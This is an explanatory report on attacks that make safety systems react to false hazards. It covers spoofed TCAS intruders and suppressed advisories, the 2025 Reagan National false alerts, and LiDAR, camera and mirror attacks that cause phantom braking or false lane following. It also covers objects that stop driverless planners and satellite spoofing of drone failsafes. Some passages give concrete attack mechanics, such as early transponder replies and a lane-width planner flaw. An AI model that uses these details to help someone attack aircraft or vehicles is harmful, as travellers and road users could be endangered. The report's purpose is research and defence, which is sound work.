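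Crews must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The rule goes back to a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, recounted in *Understanding realistic attacks on airborne collision avoidance systems* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2022). TCAS told one aircraft to descend and the other to climb. The first crew obeyed, but the second followed the controller's instruction to descend. The International Civil Aviation Organization expects pilots to react within five seconds to the first advisory and within 2.5 seconds to any later one. Some aircraft fly the advised manoeuvre automatically.

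Controllers must not interfere until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Here, the requirement that a system be unable to ignore a steering action is therefore imposed through a rule for people. The rule makes sense when the other aircraft is real, but when there is no aircraft, it takes authority away from the controller, who may be able to see on radar that nothing is there.

### The first working attacks

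An attacker who answers TCAS queries in the name of an invented aircraft can report any altitude, but distance is much harder to fake. Replying late is easy but useless, because it makes the invented aircraft seem further away than the attacker's transmitter. To make it seem nearer, the attacker has to reply early, by one microsecond for every 150 metres. For years this timing requirement protected TCAS from attacks that worked against other aviation radio systems. *On the Feasibility of Exploiting Traffic Collision Avoidance System Vulnerabilities* (Berges, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a generator of false aircraft, but tests it only on simplified simulated aircraft. In the best test run of the reply signals, nearly 60 per cent of the messages were lost.

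Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues solved the timing problem with commercially available equipment costing about $10,000. Their software replied within 100 microseconds almost every time, 28 microseconds earlier than a real transponder would. Each microsecond gained adds 150 metres of range, so an attacker up to 4.2 kilometres away could make a false aircraft appear right next to the victim. This range is calculated, because the tests took place in a shielded enclosure. They used a TCAS unit and cockpit displays certified for flight.

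In one test, a false aircraft approached from 12 nautical miles at 100 knots. Over 25 runs, the traffic advisory came when it was about 1,500 metres away and the resolution advisory at about 800. In another, the researchers placed a motionless false aircraft very close to the victim 200 times, and a resolution advisory followed within 20 seconds each time. Roughly 80 per cent of the attempts had succeeded by about 16 seconds, the time an airliner at cruising speed takes to cover 4.2 kilometres. An aircraft on approach at 80 metres per second would take over 50 seconds to cover that distance, so the attacker would have much more time near an airport. The attacker can also influence the order the crew receives, because TCAS orders a descent when a false aircraft appears above one in level flight.

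A second attack suppresses resolution advisories. Ground stations can lower TCAS's sensitivity remotely to prevent needless alerts when aircraft land side by side on parallel runways. TCAS does not authenticate the sender, so a forged command can leave the crew with only traffic advisories. The attack needs no precise timing, and every attempt in the tests worked immediately. The setting lapses after four minutes, but an attacker can renew it.

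Both attacks would be harder in real airspace than in the enclosure. The attacker would need a powerful transmitter and a receiver that could pick out one aircraft's signals among many. To cause a particular manoeuvre, they would also need to know the victim's position and movement precisely.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded in January 2025 with an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, which lists the two attacks as separate vulnerabilities. Airlines can remove the vulnerability that disables resolution advisories by installing a newer transponder or by moving to ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. CISA wrote that no mitigation was available for the vulnerability that allows false aircraft. It judged both unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory because they require very specific conditions, and it knew of no public case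 of exploitation.

### Reagan National Airport, 1 March 2025

Less than six weeks later, crews approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport began receiving collision warnings about an aircraft that nobody could see. They had good reason to take the warnings seriously, because an army helicopter and an airliner had collided near the airport on 29 January, killing 67 people.

*Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the events from radio recordings and data broadcast by the aircraft. The alerts lasted from 11:09 to 14:10 UTC, early morning in Washington. During a resolution advisory, an aircraft automatically broadcasts details of the threat, and the researchers collected 110 of these messages from eight aircraft. Of these, 106 gave the intruder's altitude as 2,300 feet. The other four, all from one aircraft, gave 2,500 feet, probably because of transmission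 errors. The median distance to the intruder was only 370 metres.

TCAS issued advisories to descend, although two of the crews reported being at only about 1,200 feet. Three aircraft aborted their landings immediately after the advisory and went around for another attempt. None of the pilots who commented over the radio saw another aircraft, even though at least two flights had clearance for a visual approach, which requires visibility of three nautical miles. Tower controllers knew of no traffic there either.

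Sources give different counts of the affected aircraft. The main text of *Unknown Target* counts ten, of which eight received resolution advisories and two received only traffic advisories. Its appendix lists eleven, nine of them with resolution advisories. The paper's table of radio transcripts places the additional flight's crew report under traffic advisories. A letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) reports ten resolution advisories and, like the paper, three go-arounds. Its figures need not contradict the paper's, because it counts advisories rather than aircraft, covers the first week of March, and includes Coast Guard aircraft, which are not in the paper's list.

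### Interference or attack?

The House letter of 14 April 2025 relays the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) explanation from an FAA briefing to committee staff. Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, the senior minority members of the committees on transportation and homeland security, signed the letter. According to the letter, the FAA analysed radio signals and traced the alerts to counter-drone equipment that the US Secret Service had activated at a nearby Department of Defense site. The FAA had approved the equipment for certain frequencies, with filters to protect neighbouring bands, but determined that the Secret Service had operated it outside the agreed limits. The FAA also received no notice that the equipment was on.

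The letter describes the breach partly as an allegation. It asks the departments which system was running and whether the Secret Service was testing it or responding to a drone. It also mentions a new internal investigation by the Department of Homeland Security.

*Unknown Target* argues that the events are consistent with a deliberate attack. It first rules out faulty equipment. The affected aircraft came from two manufacturers and dated from 2004 to 2021, so they are very unlikely to have developed the same fault in the same three hours. Aireon, a company that tracks aircraft by satellite, separately ruled out that TCAS had mistaken an aircraft's own signals for an intruder. It concluded that the intruder might have been airborne or come from a ground transmitter "used for testing or spoofing".

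If the intruder had been a fixed object at the distances TCAS measured, circles with those radii around each aircraft would meet at one point. They do not, so either the intruder moved along with the aircraft or the distances were false. A real aeroplane or helicopter that close would have been visible. A fast drone might have gone unnoticed, but it would have had to follow one airliner after another at about 80 metres per second while always reporting the same altitude. A transmitter on the ground that replied early would explain the data more simply.

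Longo, Ratto and colleagues then showed that such a transmitter is possible. The intruder at Reagan National had appeared to use an older type of transponder, which TCAS still supports. The researchers built a device that imitates this type but replies earlier than a genuine one could. In the laboratory, it made a false aircraft appear 1.9 kilometres closer than the device was. It also passed a certified avionics tester's checks, except the one for transmission power, because it had no amplifier. A stronger version could shorten the distance by more than 3.5 kilometres, but it would create two false aircraft, and nearly all the messages from Reagan National reported only one.

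The two accounts differ less than they first appear to. The researchers say that their findings fit counter-drone equipment, which could in principle display false traffic to keep aircraft out of a protected zone. The broadcasts record what TCAS received and are good evidence of a single transmitter on the ground, but nobody can tell from them who operated it or whether that person meant to affect airliners. Longo, Ratto and colleagues add that a hostile state could transmit from near a government site to cast suspicion on that government.

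The broadcasts are hard to reconcile with one version of the FAA's explanation, stray noise from a drone jammer, because the noise would have had to form valid transponder replies with the same altitude repeatedly for three hours. Equipment designed to imitate transponders could easily produce such replies, but its operators might still have been targeting drones. When the paper was written, neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board had published an official explanation.

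CISA's reassurance looks weaker even if the cause was an accident. According to the FAA, a ground transmitter unintentionally set off resolution advisories on several airliners, so the conditions for false alerts can occur outside a laboratory. According to *Unknown Target*, CISA was updating its advisory to reflect the new findings.

### Finding the transmitter from the victims' own broadcasts

Air traffic controllers at Reagan National had no quick way to tell a malfunction from a forged signal. Analysing the radio spectrum takes special equipment and trained staff. Longo, Ratto and colleagues propose locating the source using messages that the affected aircraft already broadcast, which contain the intruder's apparent distance and direction. The direction can be wrong by up to 27 degrees, and the attacker may have shortened the distance, but combining many such reports can still narrow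 down the source.

The method starts with 1,000 candidate locations, spread over the area in which the first report would place the transmitter. Each further report changes the weight w of every candidate:

new w = old w × L(direction) × L(distance)

The direction factor is 1 if the candidate lies within 6 degrees of the reported direction, declines between 6 and 27 degrees, and is close to zero beyond that. The distance factor is 1 if the candidate is at least the reported distance away, and at most that distance plus the largest amount an attacker could have subtracted. Otherwise it is close to zero. Before computing these factors, the method discards reports whose direction disagrees with most of the others, as about a third did at Reagan National. After each report, the weight concentrates around the places consistent with all the reports so far.

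In 300,000 simulated trials with two to ten affected aircraft, the median error in locating the transmitter was 855 metres for the kind of attack that best matches the events at Reagan National. It was 332 metres when the attacker shortened the distance less and 1,205 metres when they shortened it more. The calculation took about seven seconds. It assumes one stationary transmitter, but if the transmitter is moving, the region of likely locations tends to be much larger. The region that held a third of the probability had a median area of about 5 square kilometres for stationary transmitters and 155 for moving ones.

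With real data from only two aircraft, the method narrowed that region to 4.3 square kilometres within 40 minutes of the first alert. The small area supports the idea of a fixed transmitter, but it is a 33 per cent region, so the method estimated that the transmitter was twice as likely to be outside it as inside. With all the data, the best estimate was about 890 metres from the centre of P-56B, a restricted area near the approach path. The estimated probability density at P-56B was 94.1 per cent of the density at the best location. The paper reports this figure as a likelihood, but it is not the probability that the transmitter was there.

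An attacker could avoid this method by imitating a modern transponder, as in the 2024 attack. Aircraft broadcast only an identification number for this type of intruder, so controllers would have to ask pilots to read out its distance and direction from their displays. Longo, Ratto and colleagues therefore propose that aircraft broadcast these details for every type of intruder, and also for traffic advisories.

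Locating the transmitter doesn't protect the first crews to receive false alerts. In *On a Collision Course*, Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues suggest two checks that equipment on board could make before ordering a manoeuvre. One compares the reported altitude with the vertical angle from which the signal arrives, and the other uses the Doppler effect to check the closing speed. At Reagan National, the intruder always appeared to be above the aircraft. If its signals came from the ground, the first check should have shown that they were arriving from below. Authenticating the messages would be more thorough but much slower to introduce, because TCAS must accept every correctly addressed message and work with older equipment.

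### Would the successor system help?

ACAS X chooses its advisories using tables of calculated costs instead of the fixed rules in TCAS. According to *On a Collision Course*, the attack that disables resolution advisories would not work on ACAS X as described in its draft standards, because its calculations do not use the sensitivity setting. But ACAS X still depends on unauthenticated radio signals. It must also perform at least as well as TCAS, so Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues expect a false aircraft that triggers TCAS to trigger ACAS X too.

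The researchers tested this by running the official ACAS X code on 6,000 real flight paths recorded around six large airports in late 2019. The simulated attacker stood still on the ground and replied at the normal time, so the false aircraft always appeared at the attacker's true distance. The attacker could choose only the false aircraft's altitude and one of two positions under the flight path. Even with these limits, the attack caused a resolution advisory on 44 per cent of the flights. The researchers had calculated beforehand that aircraft between 2,350 and 13,306 feet would be the most exposed, because they stay within range of a ground transmitter the longest. The results supported this prediction.

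| Phase of flight | Flights with a resolution advisory, all altitudes | Flights entirely between 2,350 and 13,306 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Descending | 1,872 of 2,763 (67.8%) | 1,350 of 1,571 (85.9%) |
| Level | 423 of 2,103 (20.1%) | 397 of 658 (60.3%) |
| Climbing | 345 of 1,134 (30.4%) | 192 of 227 (84.6%) |
| All | 2,640 of 6,000 (44.0%) | 1,939 of 2,456 (78.9%) |

Descending aircraft were the easiest targets, which is worrying because crews are busiest and the airspace is most crowded during the approach to landing. A successful attack moved the aircraft an average of 590 feet from its intended altitude. Aircraft waiting to land often circle in stacks with only 1,000 feet between them, so one false advisory could bring an aircraft close enough to others to trigger genuine advisories.

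These percentages could be too high for a real attack, because the program knew each whole flight path in advance when it searched for the best attack, and no real attacker could know that. They could also be too low, because the simulated attacker could not shorten the apparent distance, which the later laboratory work shows a real one could do. The same simulation may also help defenders. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues placed the attacker at 36 points around Frankfurt airport and found that attacks worked particularly well from an area to the south. Authorities could put their radio sensors in such areas first.

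### What pilots do after repeated false alerts

The crew's reaction to repeated false alarms may do more harm than the manoeuvres of a few hundred feet that the alarms cause. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) tested how 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 responded to attacks on their instruments in a simulator. In the TCAS scenario, invisible aircraft began to approach once the pilot had climbed above 2,000 feet. The attack attempted to trigger ten alerts during the flight, in the same sequence for every pilot. The researchers expected pilots to obey three or four resolution advisories before turning the system down. Pilots can set TCAS to give only traffic advisories, or put it on standby, which stops its warnings completely.

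A second scenario used the ground proximity warning system, another monitor whose warnings require an immediate response. The pilots were about 500 feet above the ground on their approach to Birmingham when they received a false warning to pull up. On each further approach, the false warning came 250 feet higher. The researchers expected most pilots to abandon the first landing and ignore the later warnings. A third scenario used false radio guidance to the runway.

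The attacks led to missed approaches, avoidance manoeuvres and diversions to other airports. They also increased the pilots' workload and their distrust of the affected system. In each scenario at least a third of the pilots switched the system off entirely. A summary of *A View from the Cockpit* puts the figure at 38 per cent across all three scenarios.

These pilots reacted to false alarms much as the F-16 pilot had predicted for false pull-ups, though it usually took more than one. Berges and colleagues, citing the simulator study, note that pilots follow a resolution advisory even when they suspect a false alarm, and turn TCAS down only after repeated malfunctions. An attacker can therefore cause several needless manoeuvres before the crew gives up the system's protection.

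The researchers assumed a powerful attacker, most likely a state, that could follow an aircraft over a large area. The false aircraft also moved somewhat unrealistically, which may have helped pilots recognise the attack and distrust TCAS sooner. At Reagan National, by contrast, each crew met the false intruder on one short stretch of the approach and had little time to notice a pattern.

Of the 30 pilots, 28 thought that simulator training for such attacks could be valuable. The training would need careful design, because a crew that dismissed a genuine advisory would repeat the mistake of the second crew at Überlingen.

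## Can false hazards make road vehicles brake, turn or stop dangerously?

The false alerts at Reagan National kept three crews from landing as planned. A similar error on a road leaves less time to recover, because another car may be only a second or two behind. The relevant safety responses in road vehicles are emergency braking, steering a drifting car back into its lane, and stopping or pulling over a driverless vehicle.

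### Braking for a false obstacle

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver has not reacted to an imminent crash, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently. A simple version calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance to the obstacle by the car's closing speed, and brakes when this time drops below a threshold. With a threshold of 1.2 seconds, a car travelling at 30 metres per second brakes for a stationary obstacle less than 36 metres ahead.

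*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, from December 2025, tests a controller with this threshold, together with an adaptive cruise control that keeps at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. All the tests took place in simulation. The experimenters inserted errors that earlier attacks had caused into the list of detected objects that the controllers receive, without recreating any physical attack. They first ran each of six driving situations, including motorway driving, stop-and-go traffic and another car cutting in, 120 times without inserted errors. Emergency braking occurred in 6.1 per cent of those runs, always for a genuine hazard.

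| Inserted error | Driving situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False obstacle | Motorway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs |
| Car ahead vanishes for more than 0.4 seconds | Motorway | Collision in 27.3% of runs |
| Distances overestimated by 20% | Motorway | Braking 0.5 seconds later on average |
| Distances underestimated | Stop-and-go traffic | 46.2% more emergency braking, 8.1% lower average speed |
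| Detections flicker on and off | Several | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

The vanishing car did the most harm because, when it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and restarted its hazard estimate, so braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. The false obstacles caused no frontal collisions, but in 38.7 per cent of the affected runs the headway fell below 1.2 seconds immediately after the braking, which the study treats as a serious risk of a rear-end crash.

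Of the false obstacles that triggered braking, 72.6 per cent lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Braking at 6.5 metres per second squared for 0.3 seconds takes only about 2 metres per second off a car's speed, so a short false reading does little unless the car continues to brake afterwards. The study describes braking decisions as irreversible once the controller has detected a hazard, which means the response is latched.

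In the experiments, requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before the car could brake hard reduced false emergency braking by 63.7 per cent. If the sensor produces ten frames a second, a common rate for LiDAR, three frames take up to 0.3 seconds. The safeguard therefore removes roughly the brief errors that made up most of the false alarms, but an attacker who can keep the obstacle visible for half a second can still make the car brake hard.

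The exact percentages deserve some caution because some of the study's figures conflict. The study gives 1.6 seconds as the shortest time to collision in the normal runs, so a controller with a threshold of 1.2 seconds should never have braked in them, yet it reports emergency braking under normal conditions. It gives the peak deceleration for that braking as no more than 6.0 metres per second squared, but later says that 4.8 per cent of cases under normal conditions exceeded 6.5. The figures also depend on how often and for how long the experimenters inserted each error, so 41.8 per cent is not the chance that an attack would work on a road. The mechanisms are more convincing because they follow from how the controller makes decisions.

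### Making the obstacle appear

The first well-known demonstration targeted LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing its own laser pulses. An attacker who sends it suitably timed pulses can add false points to its data. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-Based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues found that forging points without optimising their arrangement seldom fooled the object detector in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. When they optimised the arrangement, about 75 per cent of attempts succeeded. They forged the pulses in a laboratory and tested the effect on driving in simulation, where one false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and another kept a waiting car at a traffic light after the light had turned green.

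Nassi and colleagues showed in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) that cameras could be fooled more easily, and in real cars. A Tesla slowed down for a projected image of a pedestrian. In another test, the car stopped for a stop sign that appeared for half a second in a roadside video advertisement. The camera system recognised the shape correctly but did not detect that it was flat. *Ghost Attack* (2026), which applies a stage illusion to face recognition, describes the weakness there and in driving systems as "depth-collapsed" sensing. It also argues that higher resolution makes sensors more vulnerable to good fakes unless designers add a defence.

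A projector requires someone to set it up near the road. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attack that avoids this by hiding the false sign in an advertisement before it is printed. Neither the printing staff nor passing drivers know the sign is there. The paper matches each of the attacker's aims to the reaction needed from the car. To cause a collision, for example, the attacker needs the car to brake suddenly, which a stop sign, a no-entry sign or a picture of an obstacle can make it do.

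*PHANTOM* (2025) uses printed pictures, distorted so that they look like a solid object only from the camera's viewpoint. In the CARLA driving simulator, the attack always worked in sunny and cloudy weather when the car was 7 to 8 metres away. The paper argues that a car this close has no time for a safe manoeuvre and must brake hard, which could cause a rear-end crash.

The danger depends on the car's speed. A car at 20 miles per hour that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops within 5 metres, so the picture could bring it to a halt. At 50 miles per hour, the car passes over a picture 8 metres ahead in just over a third of a second. Braking for that long slows it by about 6 miles per hour, which a driver behind can probably handle. A serious crash at the higher speed would again require the car to keep braking after the false obstacle had gone.

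The most direct recent evidence from a physical vehicle comes from Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, who used ordinary mirrors that cost about $60 in total. The attacker sends no signal and needs no access to the car. A laser pulse hits the mirror, bounces to some other surface and returns by the same route, but the sensor assumes that it travelled in a straight line. The distance it reports is

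d = d₁ + d₂

where d₁ is the distance from the sensor to the mirror and d₂ is the distance from the mirror to the other surface. If these are 8 and 6 metres, the sensor reports an object 14 metres away, somewhere behind the mirror. In one of the scenarios in the paper, a mirror at a street corner sends the pulses back onto the side of the car that emitted them. The car then detects its own bodywork as an obstacle in the path of its turn, about twice as far away as the mirror.

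Yahia and colleagues tested the mirror attack outdoors on a vehicle running Autoware, another open-source driving system. The false points passed through every stage of the software, and the vehicle made emergency stops for objects that did not exist. Mirrors could also hide a real traffic cone by deflecting the laser pulses away from it. Because the returning light comes from the car's own laser, a check that only confirms the pulses' source would accept it.

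This experiment used a research vehicle, so a current production car might react differently. Many production cars rely on cameras and radar, and one type of sensor could contradict a false reading from the other. But in the mirror attack, a false reading did cause an emergency stop on a physical vehicle running complete driving software. The earlier LiDAR attack had demonstrated this only in simulation.

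### False braking without an attacker

Drivers have already reported many cases of accidental false braking on public roads. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, a 2026 article in a trade magazine for truck drivers, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation in May 2023 into automatic braking on certain Freightliner trucks. It had received 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle, and some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. The investigation was still open when the article appeared. Truckers commenting on a separate proposal for heavy vehicles blamed false braking on the shadows of overpasses and guardrails in bends.

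These are complaints and comments, not measured error rates, and nobody alleges an attack. But if a shadow or guardrail at a particular place repeatedly makes a particular model brake, an attacker would not need special equipment or a false obstacle. The attacker would only have to learn where the place is and drive in front of or behind the victim so that the braking happens in dense traffic.

### What the US braking rule tests

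The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has strong reasons to want more automatic braking. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that the new standard, FMVSS 127, would save at least 362 lives and reduce or prevent 24,321 injuries a year. About 90 per cent of light vehicles built for the US market in 2022 already had some form of the technology. But the manufacturers' earlier voluntary commitment did not cover speeds above 25 miles per hour, where most deaths and injuries happen.

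FMVSS 127 also limits false braking, using two track tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road workers lay across trenches. In the other, it passes between two parked vehicles. The automatic braking system fails if it slows the car by at least 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) more than the driver's own braking would.

Both tests use ordinary objects that might confuse a sensor by accident, and neither includes deliberate deception such as a forged signal or a projected image. A car could therefore pass both and still brake hard for a projected image of a pedestrian. The standard also requires a warning when the system malfunctions, but this would not help against most of the attacks described above, because a sensor that accurately measures a misleading scene has not malfunctioned.

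The rule's discussion of public comments covers two possible alternatives to the false-braking tests: documents showing that the manufacturer followed a recognised design process, and stored data about each activation. Stored data could help investigators distinguish an attack from an ordinary fault, though it would not prevent the attack. At present, a driver whose car brakes for no reason may have little evidence to give investigators.

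*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) described litigation and a regulatory freeze that had left manufacturers unsure when the standard would apply and in what form. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA issued a press release titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the agency has only proposed the extension. The proposal would move the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the public has 60 days after its publication to comment. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change.

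In the same release, NHTSA asks for data on false braking and on the dangers of unexpected braking. In its preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The standard requires systems to activate at speeds up to 90 miles per hour. If manufacturers meet the standard by making their systems more sensitive rather than by improving the sensors, false obstacles will trigger braking more easily, including at the speeds where, by the earlier braking calculation, the driver behind needs the longest gap.

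### Turning for a false line

Lane centring steers the car continuously to keep it in the middle of its lane, so it is part of the main controller. A lane-keeping intervention is a safety response that acts only when the car seems to be leaving its lane without the driver intending it. Both usually rely on a camera that detects the painted lines, so a false line can mislead either of them.

The time available to correct the error is short. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 30 metres per second in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, and a false line makes the system turn it by two degrees. It then moves sideways at

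30 × sin 2° ≈ 1.05 metres per second

and has 0.9 metres before its side crosses the real line, which takes just under 0.9 seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would begin to correct the course when the car was already about 0.7 metres into the next lane. At 15 metres per second, the same driver would have about 1.7 seconds and could just prevent the crossing. These figures are illustrative, and a driver with both hands on the wheel might feel the turn sooner.

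The best-known experiments attacked lane centring. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Tencent Keen Security Lab, a Chinese research group, put a few small marks on the road in front of a Tesla Model S. Autopilot detected them as a lane line and turned the car towards the oncoming lane. In *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), Jing, Tang and colleagues studied the cause and found that the lane detector was so sensitive that it detected lane lines from marks that a human driver would hardly notice or would not take for a line. In their tests, a real car also followed the false line into the oncoming lane.

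Both were staged tests of one manufacturer's software from several years ago. They show that a few marks could make a production car steer the wrong way, but they are only indirect evidence about lane-keeping interventions. An intervention might brake or turn less strongly than lane centring does, and it has to overcome a driver who is already steering. But a driver who does not expect the car to turn may take longer to understand what is happening.

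*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes a more recent test on a research vehicle, in which a projector cast false lane lines onto a track at a chosen point on the vehicle's route. The paper compares this with attacks that alter the digital image after the camera has taken it. The projected lines look real to both the camera and a person nearby, and they exploit "the model's intended functionality rather than its vulnerabilities". A lane detector that ignored well-formed lines would be useless, so developers cannot remove this weakness simply by fixing a software error.

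Some newer safety layers can do more than brake. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes one for Apollo that enforces a formal version of Chinese traffic law. It sits between the module that plans the car's path and the one that carries it out, and calculates how close the plan comes to breaking each rule. If a violation is likely, it changes the part of the plan, such as speed or direction, where a change is most likely to prevent it. It is designed to keep to the original journey as far as possible instead of braking hard.

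In one of the paper's examples, the plan would take the car over a stop line at 3.89 metres per second in eight seconds, when the traffic light is expected to be red. The red-light rule requires the car to nearly stop, so the layer would have to change the plan. In tests on scenarios designed to produce violations, the layer made violations considerably less likely. But Sun and colleagues assume that the sensor data are accurate. If the light were green but the car detected a false red, the same calculation would presumably stop it in moving traffic.

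Small corrections are likely to do less harm than full braking when the alarm is false. But a layer that enforces a whole traffic code monitors many more conditions than one that only prevents collisions. It monitors signals, stop lines, rights of way, fog and snow as well as other vehicles, and an attacker needs to falsify only one of these.

### Harmless objects that stop a car for good

A driverless vehicle can also react too strongly to objects that its sensors have detected correctly. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for this problem in behavioural planners, the part of the software that decides whether to go on, stop or change lanes. They expected to find it because companies have good reason to make planners cautious. A fatal crash can ruin a driverless-car business, while a needless stop usually causes only a delay.

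The attacker in this study can only put ordinary objects near the road or drive their own car. The study counts cases in which any reasonable driver would carry on but the planner does not. It excludes objects that really block the way, since stopping for them is correct.

One flaw in Apollo shows how this happens. The planner calculates how much of the lane is free and compares the result with the width of the car, which it takes to be 2.11 metres. It starts with the edges of the lane and moves them inwards if an object is near. For safety, it adds a buffer of 0.4 metres beside every object, including objects that are not in the lane. If cardboard boxes stand just outside both edges of a lane of width W, the free width becomes

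W − 2 × 0.4

and the planner treats the lane as blocked if this is less than 2.11. In a lane 2.8 metres wide, the result is 2.0 metres, so the car stops. Yet the boxes are outside the lane, and the car could pass with about 35 centimetres to spare on each side. In a lane of 3.5 metres, the same boxes would have no effect. Each part of the rule is sensible by itself, but together they make the car stop on a road that it could safely use.

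To find such cases, Wan and colleagues wrote PlanFuzz, a program that automatically tests a planner on thousands of slightly different scenes. To judge when a stop is wrong, PlanFuzz uses rules derived from normal driving, for example that a car should not give up its route because of objects that leave its path free. It generates only objects that satisfy these rules and obey traffic law. In most scenes the planner drives on, so PlanFuzz also measures how close the planner's internal calculation was to the point where it would give up the route. It then varies the closest scenes further.

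PlanFuzz tested three planners from Apollo and Autoware in eight kinds of driving situation, starting from 11,912 simulated scenes, and found nine previously unknown flaws. Seven made the vehicle stop permanently, one otherwise prevented it from reaching its destination, and one caused an emergency stop. A manual check found no false results. Replacing individual parts of PlanFuzz with simpler methods made it take more than 3.5 times as long on average to find the flaws, or miss them altogether.

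The researchers then built three attack scenarios using simulation and sensor data recorded with real vehicles. Boxes or parked bicycles entirely off the road made a car stop permanently on an empty road or in front of an empty junction. In another scenario, the car gave up a necessary lane change because of a vehicle behind it that was staying in its lane. The researchers did not stop a real driverless car in traffic, and commercial operators use their own planners, which may not have these flaws. Finding the flaws required access to the software, but an attacker who knows about them needs only the objects to exploit them.

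Commercial vehicles seem to have had similar difficulties on public roads. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo vehicle that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that did not block the road. It called for remote help twice, but the help made things worse, and a roadside team had to come. The vehicle's display had shown its surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspect that the planner was at fault, but Waymo did not publish a cause.

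In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Each taxi stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. This false-trigger attack required no technical knowledge. It harmed nobody in the car, but a stopped taxi can block a lane or hold up an ambulance. Wan and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose where the taxi stops, such as on a motorway ramp or outside a fire station.

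### When a whole fleet waits for help

A human who can overrule a cautious planner can become a bottleneck. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in the streets. Waymo explained afterwards that its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm their decision. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

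Each car had responded reasonably to a real and unusual situation. The harm came from many cars doing so at once, which no test of a single vehicle would have shown. The effect was the same as an overload attack on a fail-closed layer. An attacker would not need to deceive any vehicle for long. Making many of them ask for help at once, or interrupting their connection to the people who answer, might be enough. Nothing suggests that anyone did this in December 2025.

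### A pull-over that caused the injury

The clearest evidence that a safety response can itself injure someone also comes from San Francisco, and again there was no attacker. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

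According to a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, published in January 2024 with the law firm Quinn Emanuel's Cruise-commissioned report, the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The vehicle was designed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact, because a stationary car there could cause a second crash. Although the monitor had correctly detected a collision, misclassifying its type was enough to trigger the wrong response.

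The expected harm from the response was far greater than from doing nothing, since the taxi had already stopped. The software could not reliably compare the two because it had no information that a person was under the car. A human driver who had just hit someone would very probably have stayed put and got out to look.

The case is relevant to attacks because pulling over requires more information than braking. The vehicle has to determine what happened, what is around it and whether the path to the roadside is clear. An attacker who can falsify any of this information might trigger a pull-over at a bad moment or direct the vehicle into an occupied space. There appears to be no public demonstration of such an attack on a commercial robotaxi.

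Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles in November 2023 so that they would remain stationary after this kind of collision. Remaining stationary is clearly better when someone may be under the car. But after a minor collision on a fast road, it exposes the car to the danger that pulling over was meant to avoid.

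## Can drone failsafes and industrial shutdown systems be exploited?

A stationary taxi can wait for help, but a drone drains its battery even while it hovers, so its safety responses, which drone makers call failsafes, have to bring it down before the charge runs out. An industrial plant can stop almost at once, but restarting it is dangerous.

The failsafes on most consumer drones are returning home, hovering and landing. If the control link drops, the drone typically waits a few seconds and then, depending on its model and settings, flies back to its take-off point, hovers or lands. When the battery runs low, it returns home, and if the charge falls further, it lands where it is. If the drone loses its satellite position or detects that the position may be wrong, it can no longer follow a route and usually hovers. At a flight boundary, such as the edge of the restricted area around an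 airport, it may stop or land.

An attacker can cause several of these conditions from a distance. Jamming cuts the control link, and jamming or spoofing the satellite signal leaves the drone with no position or a false one. A false position also affects the other failsafes, because the drone needs its position to find home and to detect a boundary. Some models also use it to calculate how much charge they need for the flight back. Suppose such a drone is 3 kilometres from home and flies at 10 metres per second, so it needs 300 seconds of charge to return. If a false position puts it 1 kilometre from home, it turns back only when it has 100 seconds of charge left plus its reserve, and it may come down before it reaches home. If the false position is 6 kilometres from home, it turns back five minutes too early.

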